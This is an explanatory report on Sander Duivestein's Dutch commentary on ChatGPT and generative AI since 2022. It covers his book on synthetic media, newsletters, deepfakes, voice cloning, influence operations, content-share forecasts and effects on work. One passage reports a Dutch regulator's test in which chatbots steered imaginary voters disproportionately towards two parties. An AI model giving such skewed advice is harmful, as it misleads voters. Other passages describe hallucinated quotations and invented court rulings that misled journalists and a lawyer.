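# Sander Duivestein's Dutch commentary on ChatGPT and generative AI since 2022

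## Who is Sander Duivestein, and where has Duivestein spoken about generative AI?

Sander Duivestein (born 1971) is a Dutch trendwatcher, author and speaker who covers how new technology affects people, companies and society. SogetiLabs, the research network of the Capgemini-owned IT services company Sogeti, lists him as a trend analyst at VINT (*Verkenningsinstituut Nieuwe Technologie*), Sogeti's research institute for new technology. The profile *Sander Duivestein*, from the speakers' agency The Next Speaker, dates the start of his career as a researcher and speaker to 2005. His earlier reports for VINT covered social media, cloud computing, wearable devices and big data. Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or video from patterns learned in existing material. Duivestein was writing about it before November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released the chatbot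 ChatGPT and the topic spread from specialists to the general public.

He is also a columnist. Sprekershuys' *Sander Duivestein*, another agency profile, lists work for the daily newspaper Trouw and the trade sites Emerce and Marketingfacts, and calls him the most widely read blogger on Frankwatching, a Dutch site about communication. Agencies write such pages to sell bookings, and parts of this one are old. It dates his appearances on the television programmes Pauw en Witteman, Brandpunt and Nieuwsuur to "last year", but Pauw en Witteman went off the air in 2014. The page is fair evidence that Dutch editors consulted him about technology, but not of anything he told them about ChatGPT.

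Duivestein works for a company that earns its money by helping organisations adopt new technology, and event organisers hire him separately as a speaker. Both roles give him a reason to present new technology as major and urgent, in alarming talks as well as hopeful ones, though this does not make his claims wrong. A client from the asset manager Robeco summed up the message of one talk as "embrace the digital world" in a testimonial that The Next Speaker prints.

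### The book "Echt Nep"

Much of the later commentary goes back to *Echt Nep* ("Real Fake"), a book Duivestein wrote with Menno van Doorn, the director of VINT, and Thijs Pepping, a fellow analyst there. It came out in Dutch and English in October 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Van Doorn (2021), in *New Book Alert*, described it as the result of two years of exploration, which started in Oxford with a team that the philosopher Luciano Floridi had put together.

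*Echt nep* (van Doorn, Duivestein and Pepping, 2021) argues that people have always manipulated reality and that digital tools let them take this further. The book opens with a photograph that Levin Handy published in 1902. It appears to show General Ulysses S. Grant on horseback during the American Civil War, but Handy had assembled it from three pictures, and the scene never took place. The English edition, *Real Fake*, adds older cases. Egyptian hieroglyphs record the battle of Kadesh as a glorious victory for Ramses II, who in fact narrowly escaped capture. In 1835 the New York Sun told its readers about bat-like creatures living on the moon.

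These cases show that forgery is old, but not whether cheap forgery is a different thing from expensive forgery. The second half of the book's thesis addresses that question by arguing that creative power has moved "from Hollywood to the home". The book counts four media revolutions: the printing press, then radio and television, then the web and mobile devices, and now media that software makes or alters automatically. The first three spread knowledge and sped up its distribution. The fourth, the book argues, gives everyone the means to adjust reality to their liking. The book is mostly cheerful about this and promises synthetic media a "golden future", though it concedes that a shared truth becomes less self-evident.

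They use *synthetic media* as an umbrella term for text, images, sound or video that AI has made or altered. The light kind includes video calls that smooth out wrinkles or filter out the rustle of a colleague's crisps, and the heavy kind includes virtual humans and convincing fake videos.

The term *deepfake* is narrower than *synthetic media*. It means image, sound or video that is made or altered with AI and falsely appears authentic. Van Doorn and colleagues trace the word to the internet forum Reddit in 2017, where it meant pasting one person's head onto another's body in a video. Its meaning has since widened. *Deepfakes*, a Dutch legal study by Van der Sloot, Wagensveld and Koops, includes material fabricated from nothing as well as altered recordings, and *Increase in deepfakes also affects healthcare providers*, by the Nijmegen hospital Radboudumc, includes imitated voices. An AI-made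 cartoon of a talking cat is synthetic media but not a deepfake, because it does not appear authentic. Handy's photograph is neither, since he worked without AI, although the Dutch edition captions it as the deepfake's ancestor.

### How the software works

A *language model*, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. To train one, developers split a huge amount of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each round of predictions, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct tokens more probable. Over many rounds, those numbers come to reflect grammar, style and many facts. Van Cranenburgh, van Noord and Bewersdorf (2023), in *ChatGPT*, slides for a lecture at the University of Groningen, describe such a model as statistical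 and probabilistic, without hard-coded rules or templates. To turn the model into a chatbot, people then judge its answers, and developers train it to produce answers more like the ones those people prefer.

A small example makes the prediction step concrete. The probabilities are invented. Suppose the text so far is "The Dutch parliament meets in", and the model gives these odds for the next word:

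| Next word | Probability (invented) |
|---|---|
| The | 0.80 |
| Amsterdam | 0.12 |
| a | 0.08 |

The software draws one word according to these odds. If it draws "The", it adds the word to the text and runs the model again, which might now give "Hague" 0.95 and "Netherlands" 0.05. The chance of the correct answer, "The Hague", is then 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. In about 12 out of 100 runs, the software produces "Amsterdam", which is just as fluent but wrong. Such an error is a *hallucination*, a false statement that a language model presents as fact. The software draws true words more often only because training has usually made them more likely.

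The example also corrects a point in an opinion article on ChatGPT, which the newspaper NRC published in December 2022 and Pepping (2022) reprinted in English in *Issue #94*. The article rightly contrasts the chatbot with a calculator, which returns 4 for 2 + 2 every time, but wrongly attributes the chatbot's varying answers to its choosing the most likely outcome. The answers vary because the chatbot draws words at random. A program that always took the likeliest word would, in principle, give the same answer each time.

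Models have gained abilities since then. *Prachtige onbetrouwbare technologie* (Wiggers, 2025), a lecture at the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences, has short sections on reasoning and tool use, two features ChatGPT did not have at launch.

Image generators such as OpenAI's DALL-E 2 learn from captioned pictures. During training, the software adds random noise to a picture, and the model learns to estimate that noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, while the user's text steers each step towards images that fit the description. In *Issue #83*, Duivestein (2022) presented Meta's video generator, Make-A-Video, to newsletter readers. It used captioned images to learn what things look like and videos without captions to learn how they move.

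*Voice cloning* uses AI to imitate a particular person's voice from recordings. In a common design, one part of the system condenses the recordings into a set of numbers that capture the sound of the voice. A second part uses those numbers to predict how the voice would pronounce any written text, and a third turns the prediction into audible sound. The system may need only a short sample of the new voice because it has already learned from many other speakers how speech works in general.

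### The commentary, by date

Duivestein's interest in these tools was public by 2019. In *Machines met verbeeldingskracht*, a Dutch report on generative AI and deepfakes, Duursma (2019) thanks him among the people who read along, commented or edited. Speakers Academy's *Sander Duivestein* includes an undated description of a talk, "Nep is het nieuwe echt" ("Fake is the new real"), that mentions face-swapping and Lyrebird, a voice-cloning program. The description appears to come from about the same period, since a neighbouring talk on the page treats the French yellow-vest protests of late 2018 as recent news.

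VINT's weekly Real Fake newsletter probably started some months before the book. Issue 83 came out on 4 October 2022, so at one issue a week the first would have appeared in March 2021. In *Issue 40*, which dates from around the end of 2021 judging by its contents, Duivestein linked to a deepfake scam on Instagram. He also discussed brain-computer interfaces and asked whether he or a Big Tech company would control his thoughts in future.

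In late September 2022 he spoke about the book at AG TechFest 2022 and afterwards had a hologram made of himself, according to the newsletter of 4 October. In the same issue, Duivestein repeated a false report that the actor Bruce Willis had sold the rights to his face to a deepfake company. He expected such deals to become common practice, and asked whether audiences want to hear synthetic voices and see synthetic characters on the big screen. An update in that issue corrected the report, citing the BBC.

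ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022. Within two months, it had more than a hundred million users, according to Sogeti's *Het grote AI experiment* (2024). Duivestein's first dated comment on generative AI after the launch came six days after it, in *Issue #92* (Duivestein, 2022). He quoted a prediction that generative AI would amount to "autocomplete for everything" and added, "I think this is so true." The NRC article followed in mid-December.

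By then Duivestein and his two co-authors on the book were also making Metacast, a fifteen-minute podcast in which they met every Monday morning to discuss a "masterstroke in the Metaverse". The seventh episode was out by 21 December 2022. Its announced subject was virtual worlds, so it may not have discussed ChatGPT. Van Doorn hosts a separate podcast, Sogeti's *Playing With Reality*. Sprekershuys also links to a video of Duivestein about the 2022 VINT Symposium and to an undated podcast episode on synthetic media.

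There is less dated material from 2023 on. Duivestein gave a keynote that year. SogetiLabs' page *Sander Duivestein* collects VINT reports under his name, including *The Intelligent Interface*, on AI as the new way into information at work; *Autopilot Yes/No*, on AI agents that take over tasks and decisions; and *Vibe Coding*, on turning plain-language instructions into working software. The page gives no dates, but the term "vibe coding" only came into use in early 2025. A recorded SogetiLabs talk, *Synthetic Data is the Holy Grail of AI*, is also undated.

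Searches for BNR, the Dutch business radio station, and the public television programme EenVandaag found no recording or transcript of Duivestein on this subject, though he may still have appeared on either. The list above is a minimum, since it also does not cover NPO Radio 1, the broadcaster RTL or the trade magazine AG Connect.

### Who wrote the NRC article?

The fullest text on ChatGPT from this circle is the NRC article, which warns that the chatbot undermines truth and calls for limits on its use. No available source names its author. Pepping posted the English version on 21 December 2022 under the heading "Restrict the use of ChatGPT", with a closing line that NRC had published it the week before. Pepping's biography is at the foot of the page, but it identifies only who posted the newsletter, because the October issue, which Duivestein posted, has his biography in the same place.

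The available hints do not point to one writer. The newsletter normally puts other people's texts in quotation marks, and this article has none around it, which suggests that someone on the team wrote it. Duivestein had been a newspaper columnist, but the bookseller's page for Pepping, van Doorn and Duivestein's *Real Fake* (2021) describes Pepping's reflections as a regular feature in newspapers. The tone does not identify the writer either, because the article is far gloomier than the book, which all three men had put their names to. Joint authorship is also possible. Until a copy with a byline is found, the article is evidence of what the newsletter published, and its sentences should not be attributed to Duivestein.

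Duivestein can safely be credited as sole author of only a small body of text, the remarks between the quotations in the newsletters under his name, such as the one about autocomplete and the question about synthetic voices. The introduction to the book at the top of those newsletters seems to be the team's standard blurb, since it speaks of "our take" and is word for word the same in October and December 2022. *Echt Nep* has three authors, and the VINT reports, written as "we", are best treated as the institute's work.

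The content of the agency profiles is harder to attribute. Sprekershuys and Speakers Academy carry several of the same talk descriptions, one in English and the other in Dutch, which suggests a common text that Duivestein may have supplied. The Next Speaker presents forecasts about AI in business in its own words, and a reader cannot tell whether they paraphrase him or advertise him. The same profile gives the October 2021 book a subtitle about "the era of ChatGPT", although ChatGPT did not yet exist. The first edition's subtitle referred to the age of AI.

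## Why would ChatGPT endanger truth, journalism and democracy?

The NRC article of December 2022 argues that ChatGPT threatens democracy because it makes the truth harder to find. The English version that Pepping posted begins with how quickly people adopted it. More than a million people used ChatGPT in its first five days, while Facebook took 304 days to reach that number and the iPhone took 74. The article describes the chatbot as a "stochastic parrot" that doesn't reason or understand anything. Its answers are probabilistic, unlike a calculator's, and it hallucinates facts. The article warns that malicious people will use it as a weapon in an online information war, just as AI is about to produce most digital content. The greatest danger, according to the article, is that people will no longer be able to find out what is true, rather than that they will believe the fabrications.

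The adoption figures give this argument little support. An iPhone user had to buy a phone, while anyone with an internet connection could try ChatGPT for free, so the comparison partly measures how easy each product was to try. Popularity makes a defect more important, but it isn't evidence of one. The article also reports the view of unnamed experts that ChatGPT gives the right answer instantly and will end Google's dominance in search, which is in tension with its warning shortly afterwards that the chatbot makes things up.

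### Can a "parrot" reason?

A chatbot's reliability depends on how much of the probability falls on true statements, which varies with the model and the subject. Choosing words by probability does not by itself make an answer false, since a chatbot can phrase one true answer in many ways. A program that always gives the same answer can still be wrong: if training had made "Amsterdam" the most likely word in the earlier example about the Dutch parliament, a program that always chose the most likely word would have been wrong every time.

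The parrot metaphor comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which argues that a language model stitches together word sequences from its training data without reference to meaning. The NRC article goes further and claims that ChatGPT does not reason at all.

Piek Vossen, professor of computational lexicology at VU Amsterdam, used the same image that month but thought the excitement misplaced. He told de Jong (2022), in *Professor Piek Vossen*, that ChatGPT was somewhat better than the earlier versions it built on, but not a revolution. He said it did not understand what it was writing about and that a six-year-old was still smarter. He expected the system to be obsolete within five years because language and people would have changed.

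Vossen was right about ChatGPT's origins, since OpenAI had made it by further training a model it already had. But his conclusion that nothing fundamental had changed has not held up well. In October 2025, the Dutch science journalist Bennie Mols looked back on three years of ChatGPT under the heading "Toen de papegaai begon te denken" ("When the parrot began to think"). Mols traced the path from "toevalspapegaai" (stochastic parrot) to a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school pupils.

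A year later, AI was solving problems that professional researchers had failed to solve. In November 2026, a system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased model from the AI company Anthropic, proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open question about the advantage of quantum computers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that the proof has a certificate from Lean. In this programming language, a computer checks that every step of a proof follows from earlier steps by fixed rules, so an argument with a gap fails even if it is fluent.

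Such proofs refute the claim that language models cannot reason, at least for the models of 2026, but they do not show that a model understands things as a person does, through experience of the world. Vossen's comparison with a child may still hold for much of what a child learns by touching and moving. His forecast of obsolescence came true, though not in the way he intended, because better models replaced the one from 2022 well within the five years.

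Most writing also lacks the kind of check that mathematics has, since no program can certify a medical claim or a quotation the way Lean certifies a proof. In the NRC article's example of hallucination, ChatGPT was instructed to describe how crushed porcelain added to breast milk can support an infant's digestion, and it answered affirmatively. The instruction assumes a dangerous falsehood, and the most likely continuation of such a text is consistent with that assumption. The article calls the answer "downright malicious", but a program can produce it without malice, simply by continuing the text. The answer is still dangerous, because a worried parent could ask a similar question in good faith.

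### Fake images, cloned voices and influence campaigns

According to the article, OpenAI held back earlier models mainly because it feared misuse, then dropped all hesitation with ChatGPT. OpenAI did withhold the full version of its GPT-2 model for that reason in February 2019. But it released that version nine months later, so its hesitation had ended three years before ChatGPT.

Duivestein made a similar case about image generators under his own name in *ISSUE #105* of the Real Fake newsletter (Duivestein, 2023). He discussed a week in which Midjourney pictures had fooled people around the world. They showed Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket, Donald Trump in a prison jumpsuit and the WikiLeaks founder Julian Assange apparently dying in his cell. Thierry Baudet, then leader of the far-right Dutch party Forum for Democracy, had shared the Assange picture. Duivestein concluded that laypeople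 could no longer tell real from fake, and he expected video to reach the same level within six months.

That deadline was too short. OpenAI first showed its video generator Sora in February 2024, ten months later, and even the clips it selected contained visible errors. The technology did move in the predicted direction, though. By October 2025, companies could add clips from Sora's successor directly to their business videos.

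The Assange picture carried the words "Property of E.", which Duivestein himself identified as the trademark of a known maker of fakes. Anyone who looked that up could have exposed the picture, so Baudet's mistake owed at least as much to not checking as to the quality of the image, which suggests a different lesson from the one Duivestein drew. Specialists interviewed about the Trump and Pope pictures doubted that a new crisis was at hand, according to the Reuters Institute's *Will AI-generated images create a new crisis for fact-checkers?* One of them was Eliot Higgins, founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, who had himself made the best-known pictures of Trump's supposed arrest.

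Three weeks later, Duivestein (2023) wrote about voice cloning in *ISSUE #108*, prompted by "Heart on My Sleeve", a song that imitated the voices of the pop stars Drake and The Weeknd. People had played it more than 250,000 times on Spotify before streaming services removed it. Duivestein warned that artists might drop out of the creative process altogether, and wrote of "an internet without humans". He also saw new creative possibilities, and named three programs readers could use to try voice cloning themselves.

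The more serious uses of cloned voices have been in politics and crime. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received a phone call that imitated President Joe Biden. Nover reported in *Hello?* that an ally of Biden's Democratic challenger Dean Phillips had made it with software from ElevenLabs. Van Brecht and Schotanus (2024) wrote in *Stem misleiding*, a study for the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security, that criminals abroad already regularly used voice cloning for deception and fraud.

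More of this activity seems to be motivated by money than by politics. Fortune (2025) reported that Surfshark, an online security company, counted 580 deepfake incidents in the first half of 2025, compared with 150 in all of 2024. Total losses to deepfake fraud had reached $897 million, including $401 million from the most common scheme, which used a public figure's likeness to promote a fake investment. Surfshark has a commercial interest in the threat, and the increase may partly reflect more reporting, but it is too large to dismiss on those grounds.

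During the campaign for the Dutch parliamentary election of 29 October 2025, two members of parliament for the PVV, Geert Wilders's far-right party, ran a Facebook page that spread AI-made images of Frans Timmermans, leader of the joint green and labour list, GroenLinks-PvdA. One image showed him under arrest. The daily newspaper De Volkskrant revealed who was behind the page, and Wilders apologised two days before the vote. Nobody can say how many votes the images changed. The case fits the NRC article's prediction that people would use such tools to manipulate the perception of others, although that prediction was about "trolls, bots and foreign governments" rather than members of parliament.

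Foreign influence operations that use ChatGPT have had mixed results. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (The Record, 2026) describes two operations whose accounts OpenAI banned in October 2026. The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know who they were working for. The operators also used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of the operation's claims spread far enough to draw official denials. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. Their AI-written comments on social media appear to have drawn little attention.

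The comments most closely match the flood of easily produced machine text that the NRC article warned about, and they had the least effect. The operators had more effect where they added something ChatGPT could not supply, such as an office with staff or a place in an existing publication. However, OpenAI can only report what it detects on its own service, so its reports miss the best-hidden campaigns.

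The weak response was probably not due to poor writing. EU DisinfoLab, which monitors disinformation, summarised a July 2026 experiment in which language models impersonated guests on the BBC debate programme Question Time. Participants found the imitations more authentic, relevant and coherent than the guests' real answers. The researcher Davide Ceolin told Computer Weekly that older methods of spotting fake news relied partly on clumsy language, a clue that is disappearing.

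### Where did the forecast of 90 percent come from?

The NRC article warns that AI would generate or manipulate 90 percent of digital content by 2025, but does not say who made the forecast. Duivestein used the same percentage in both of his April 2023 newsletters, with 2026 as the year, and credited Europol, the European Union's police agency. He stated the forecast more strongly than Europol did. *Facing reality?* (Europol, 2022) says experts estimate that as much as 90 percent of online content *may* be synthetic by 2026, while Duivestein told his readers that AI *will* generate *more than* 90 percent of all information on the internet.

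Europol's only support for its "experts" is a footnote to Nina Schick's 2020 book on deepfakes. In an article for ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, Schick attributed a narrower forecast to "some experts": 90 percent of online *video* within five to seven years. She acknowledged that this might be ambitious. PetaPixel's *90% of Online Content Could be Generated by AI by 2025* (2023) reported a January 2023 interview in which the forecast covered all online content and the date was 2025. The interview came a month after the NRC article, so it cannot have been the article's source. Schick later told Opinno, an innovation consultancy, that the figure "represents my view".

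Schick also advises Synthesia, which sells AI-generated video, according to *Nina Schick*, a profile by the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA. In *The chaotic future of AI video is coming soon*, Synthesia's chief executive, Riparbelli (2025), recalled predicting in 2020 that AI would generate 95 percent of internet content by 2025. Whether one forecast influenced the other is unclear. Neither was a measurement, and people with a stake in synthetic video helped spread the idea.

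Measured shares are much lower. Graphite, a firm that advises websites on search rankings, used AI detectors to check a random sample of 65,000 English-language articles from January 2020 to May 2025. It counted an article as AI-generated if the detectors attributed more than half of the text to AI. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reported that the share rose steeply after ChatGPT's launch, and that AI articles briefly outnumbered human ones before the two evened out. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) puts the share at about 52 percent. When Graphite repeated the study in early 2026 with three detectors instead of two, it found 50 percent.

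These figures cover only written articles in English, not video, pictures or private messages, and detectors make mistakes. Many writers also mix their own sentences with a chatbot's, so half may be an underestimate. The NRC article's phrase "generated or manipulated" is broader still and could include any photo that a phone has touched up with AI, which nobody has measured. For written articles, the only category with a decent count, the forecast was far too high. Even so, AI was writing roughly half of new articles only about two years after ChatGPT's launch, which few people outside the field would have expected in 2022.

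Readers see fewer AI-generated articles than the number published suggests. In a follow-up by Graphite that UTS describes, 14 percent of the articles that ranked in Google's search results were AI-generated, as were 18 percent of the articles that ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity drew on. As long as search engines keep most of these articles out of their results, their volume is poor evidence for the "information apocalypse" predicted in the NRC article.

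### The liar's dividend

According to both the NRC article and Duivestein, the deeper harm is that people come to doubt genuine evidence. The *liar's dividend* is the advantage a liar gains when fakes are common enough that people can dismiss real evidence as fake. In August 2024, for instance, Donald Trump claimed that AI had produced a photograph of the crowd that met his opponent Kamala Harris at an airport near Detroit. The crowd was real, and reporters there had filmed it. Trump could cast doubt on the photograph without faking anything because his followers knew such a picture could be fake.

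Duivestein first applies the term to lies that confuse people through sheer repetition, which is a different effect. He then gives its actual meaning, that anyone can now dismiss anything as a deepfake. He expects the result to be apathy towards reality and the loss of a shared truth.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether the tactic works in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read a report or watched video of a real scandal involving a politician, then saw one of several responses the researchers had written for the politician. In some, the politician falsely called the story misinformation and stressed that nobody can know what is true any more. In others, the politician blamed opponents for the supposed lie and called on supporters to rally. Comparison groups saw, for example, an apology or no response.

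Both kinds of false claim raised support for the politician across party lines when used against written reports, and they worked better than apologising or staying silent. They had little effect against video. The claims did not lower people's general trust in the media, which counts against Duivestein's expectation of apathy, although a single survey cannot measure any effect of years of exposure.

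Politicians could deny a written report long before ChatGPT, so the result for text shows that the liar's dividend is real but not that AI has increased it. AI could make a bigger difference with video, by weakening a kind of evidence that denials could not overcome. The researchers did their fieldwork before anyone could generate a convincing video from a sentence of text, so their reassuring result for video may no longer hold.

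Experts have mixed views of the danger. Fact-checkers, journalists and academics in the survey *On the same page* strongly agreed that AI-made disinformation may cause confusion about what is real. Most of them also saw the worry about generative AI as one of the panics that often surround new technologies. These views are compatible, since people can exaggerate a real problem.

In April 2023, Duivestein advised readers to trust nothing on the internet by default. That offers some protection against fakes, but a reader who follows it will also reject authentic recordings, which helps liars deny them. Vossen also feared that people would stop trusting anything they read, which could mean the end of the internet. On this point he was closer to the NRC article than his dismissal of ChatGPT suggests. So far, people have not turned away from the internet.

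### False quotations and skewed voting advice

The NRC article is mostly about people who set out to deceive, but some of the best-documented Dutch cases since then involve no such intention. In 2026, NRC investigated Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor-in-chief who had left years before the paper ran its ChatGPT article. He was by then a fellow for "Journalism and Society" at the publisher Mediahuis, where his work included exploring the responsible use of AI in newsrooms. According to DutchNews' *Former NRC editor suspended for using AI quotes which are fake*, 15 of the 53 pieces he had written since October 2025 contained false quotations. Mediahuis suspended Vandermeersch, who admitted using language models to help write his newsletter and said he had fallen for their hallucinations.

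More than a quarter of the pieces contained errors that a phone call to the person quoted could have caught. Vandermeersch knew the risk better than most users, so awareness alone evidently offers little protection. A false quotation is also harder to notice than the porcelain answer because it doesn't look absurd.

In March 2026, the newspaper De Telegraaf had to correct an article about Dutch travellers stranded in the Middle East. The article quoted a "Tamara Harema", who claimed to be chartering planes out of the region. Bellingcat could find no such flight, and her photograph appeared to be AI-generated. In this case somebody probably did mean to deceive, and the newspaper spread the deception to more people.

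Neither case shows how common such errors are. In spring 2025, researchers in Leiden found that Dutch journalism still made little use of image generators (Leiden University, *Leiden researchers call for new guidelines for AI-generated images in journalism*, 2025). The paper *Breaking the News?* (2025) argues that the attention to disinformation has obscured a slower change, including in how journalists do their everyday work. The Vandermeersch case is part of that slower change.

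Chatbots can also mislead voters without a malicious user. Shortly before the 2025 election, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, tested the voting advice of four chatbots. It gave them profiles of imaginary voters and compared their answers with those of two established online voting aids. In 56 percent of cases the chatbots put either the PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA first, and one chatbot did so in more than 80 percent. They almost never recommended some other parties, including the Christian Democratic CDA, even when a voter's views exactly matched the party's positions.

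In the election, the PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA together won 46 of the 150 seats, and the CDA won 18. The chatbots had thus steered imaginary voters towards two large parties at opposite ends of the debate, at the expense of other parties with considerable support. The authority tested only the advice, so it is unknown how many real voters followed such recommendations.

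## What would generative AI change in work and education?

In the newsletter of 6 December 2022, Duivestein comments on what ChatGPT could do for its users and does not mention harm to public debate. Most of the issue is quotation, and only about seven sentences on AI appear to be his own. For instance, the remark that ChatGPT put humanity on the verge of a "new Copernican revolution" comes from a tweet by the Dutch inventor Boyan Slat.

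Duivestein agreed with a prediction that generative AI would be "autocomplete for everything". Autocomplete on a phone suggests the next word, but with generative AI an office employee might type "late delivery, apologise, offer 10 percent off" and get a complete letter to the customer. The employee still decides what the letter should achieve and whether it is correct, but no longer writes the sentences. The phrase fits this kind of drafting better than it fits AI agents, which carry out a series of steps and may show the employee only the result.

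Duivestein also expected software to infer what users want. At the time, he wrote, users had to search diligently for the right text commands. An office manager moving a meeting with such commands has to specify the meeting, the participants, the possible dates and the tone of the message. A program that inferred intent would need only "Thursday doesn't work". He thought it could fill in the rest from the commands of millions of other users, as Google does when it completes a search query.

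That method works for requests that many people make in the same way, but other people's commands contain nothing about this manager's diary. In *The Age of AI has Begun*, published in March 2023, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates described a more promising route, a personal agent that reads the user's emails and knows about their meetings. Such an agent needs much more private information, and Gates asked whether an insurance company could question it without the user's permission. The move away from commands took time, and in October 2024 Sogeti's *De intelligente interface*, a VINT report on AI as the new interface, still had a whole chapter on prompting.

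Duivestein's third claim was that ChatGPT challenged the core of Google's search engine. He asked why anyone would click on a link if the "generated internet" has all the answers. A personnel officer who uses a search engine to look up the notice period for a temporary contract has to find the rule on one of the linked pages, while a chatbot gives an answer at once. But the official page also shows who issued the rule and when, so one good reason to click is to check the chatbot's answer. *Het grote AI-experiment*, the Sogeti report, describes a lawyer who didn't check and cited court rulings that ChatGPT had invented, which the judge noticed.

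### What VINT told companies in 2023

In 2023, Duivestein gave a keynote called "The Age of Generative AI" at Sogeti's Executive Summit in Cannes. *Executive Summit ’23* (Pepping, 2024) gives the event's theme, "Scarcity in Abundance", but does not describe Duivestein's argument. The organisers wanted to develop an optimistic scenario for a world in which scarcity had returned, and they urged companies to think carefully about which technologies to use.

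VINT published *Het grote AI-experiment* ("The great AI experiment"), dated November 2023 in its imprint, in a series with the same theme. Van Doorn, Duivestein, Pepping and Tijana Nikolic, AI lead at Sogeti in the Netherlands, wrote it. They admitted that ChatGPT had surprised them too. They had seen generative AI coming, but had not expected it to reach a hundred million users so quickly, or text rather than images to attract those users.

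The four authors argued that AI is meant to help and inspire people at work, not to replace them. They cited an experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant finished their work 55.8 percent faster. They credited the gain to ChatGPT, although the study in their footnote tested GitHub Copilot. In another experiment, researchers gave writing tasks to 444 highly educated workers and let half use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT were more productive and produced better work, and the gap between strong and weak performers narrowed. Both experiments measured performance on set tasks, so they cannot show whether employers will later need fewer people.

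The report also cites earlier job forecasts, which differed widely. In 2013, the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne estimated that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation. The consultancy Deloitte used their method to calculate that 2 to 3 million Dutch jobs were in danger. In 2019, the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, considered only 11.4 percent of Dutch jobs vulnerable. All three expected creative work to be fairly safe, yet illustrators and copywriters were among the first to face competition from generative AI.

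### "Use AI or go out of business"

The speaker profile from The Next Speaker contains a much bolder forecast. By the end of this decade, it claims, the only companies will be those that use AI and those that are going out of business. Much of the passage closely follows Gates's essay:

| Gates | The Next Speaker |
|---|---|
| AI is "as fundamental as the creation of the microprocessor" | The same phrase, presented as a lesson of Duivestein's book |
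| AI will change how people work, learn, travel, get health care and communicate | The same list in the same order, with "play" added |
| "Entire industries will reorient around it" | "Entire industries will reorient themselves around it" |
| Businesses will "distinguish themselves by how well they use it" | Companies will use AI or go out of business |

Fortune (2023) reported on the essay on 21 March 2023, seventeen months after the book came out. The profile does not credit Gates, and he did not predict that companies without AI would fail.

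That part matches a forecast by Peter Diamandis, a co-founder of Singularity University, whom the Sogeti team did credit. They quoted him as a critic of companies such as JPMorgan, Samsung and Verizon, which had barred staff from using ChatGPT for fear of leaking customer data or program code. In their version, the companies that survive make full use of AI, while in the profile they only have to use it. The Sogeti report itself concludes, more mildly, that companies must experiment with AI to renew themselves. It also concedes that nobody knows how far or how fast generative AI will develop, which makes a deadline hard to justify.

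The deadline is still a few years off, but Dutch companies are adopting AI quickly. *Increasing use of AI by business* (2025), from the national statistics office CBS, reports that 22.7 percent of companies with ten or more workers used AI in 2024, up almost 9 percentage points in a year. TechCentral.ie's *Companies use AI most often for marketing or sales* (2025) gives later CBS figures that seem to cover smaller companies as well. One in six businesses used AI in 2025, double the share of two years earlier. Among companies with 50 to 250 employees, the share rose from 20 to 45 percent.

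If the overall share kept doubling every two years, it would reach about a third in 2027 and two thirds in 2029. The forecast would then come true only if the remaining third of Dutch businesses were closing. Even this assumes faster growth than is likely, because growth usually slows once the keenest users have joined.

UWV, the agency that pays Dutch unemployment benefits, found much wider use of AI than CBS did. In one year, the share of employers where nobody used AI fell from 60 to 34 percent, and the share reporting fairly to very heavy use doubled to 32 percent. The difference may be partly due to employees who use a chatbot on their own initiative. UWV interprets the increase as a sign that employers are experimenting, and notes that many AI pilots fail.

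These figures don't show that companies need AI to survive. In Romania, only 5.2 percent of companies with ten or more employees used it in 2025, compared with 42 percent in Denmark and 20 percent across the EU, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. A CBS study reported by IO+ (2025) found that Dutch companies that use AI tend to be larger, file more patent applications and invest more in information technology. They may also add more value, though this needs further research. Large, innovative companies can more easily afford AI, so their success may lead them to adopt it as well as result from it.

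The forecast could also come true in a trivial sense. As Microsoft and other suppliers build AI into ordinary office software, almost every company with a computer will use some, and using AI will no longer distinguish companies that do well from companies that fail.

### Which jobs are under pressure?

UWV reported that the Netherlands has fewer entry-level jobs, partly because AI does more of the work that young employees used to do. Its adviser Frank Verduijn told the broadcaster EO that ChatGPT could already search legal texts for lawyers, a task junior staff do. He said AI eliminates few whole jobs but takes over individual tasks in almost every occupation.

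Ton Wilthagen, a professor of labour market studies, was less alarmed. He pointed out that AI has no arms or legs, and that the Netherlands has large care and construction sectors. He also attributed weak recruitment to global uncertainty and high wage costs. Both men could be right, because an employer worried about costs has more reason to leave a junior post empty if software can do part of the work.

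Levels and Schokker (2026) explain in *AI vraagt om herziening van expertiseontwikkeling* why AI's effect differs so much between jobs. Jobs disappear, they argue, when people can write down the knowledge a task requires and the software's output is reliable enough to use without a human check, as with data entry or customer service staff who answer standard questions. A family doctor, by contrast, can use AI to explore possible diagnoses but still needs years of experience and knowledge of the patient to choose between them. They report that employment among young Dutch people in occupations exposed to AI seems to have fallen, though some economists doubt that AI is replacing workers.

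### Homework and learning

The Sogeti report briefly discusses schools, though Duivestein's own remarks in the December newsletter do not. The report expresses hope about Khanmigo, an AI tutor that gives pupils immediate feedback, made by the online education platform Khan Academy. It also raises the question of whether students would lose some of their command of language.

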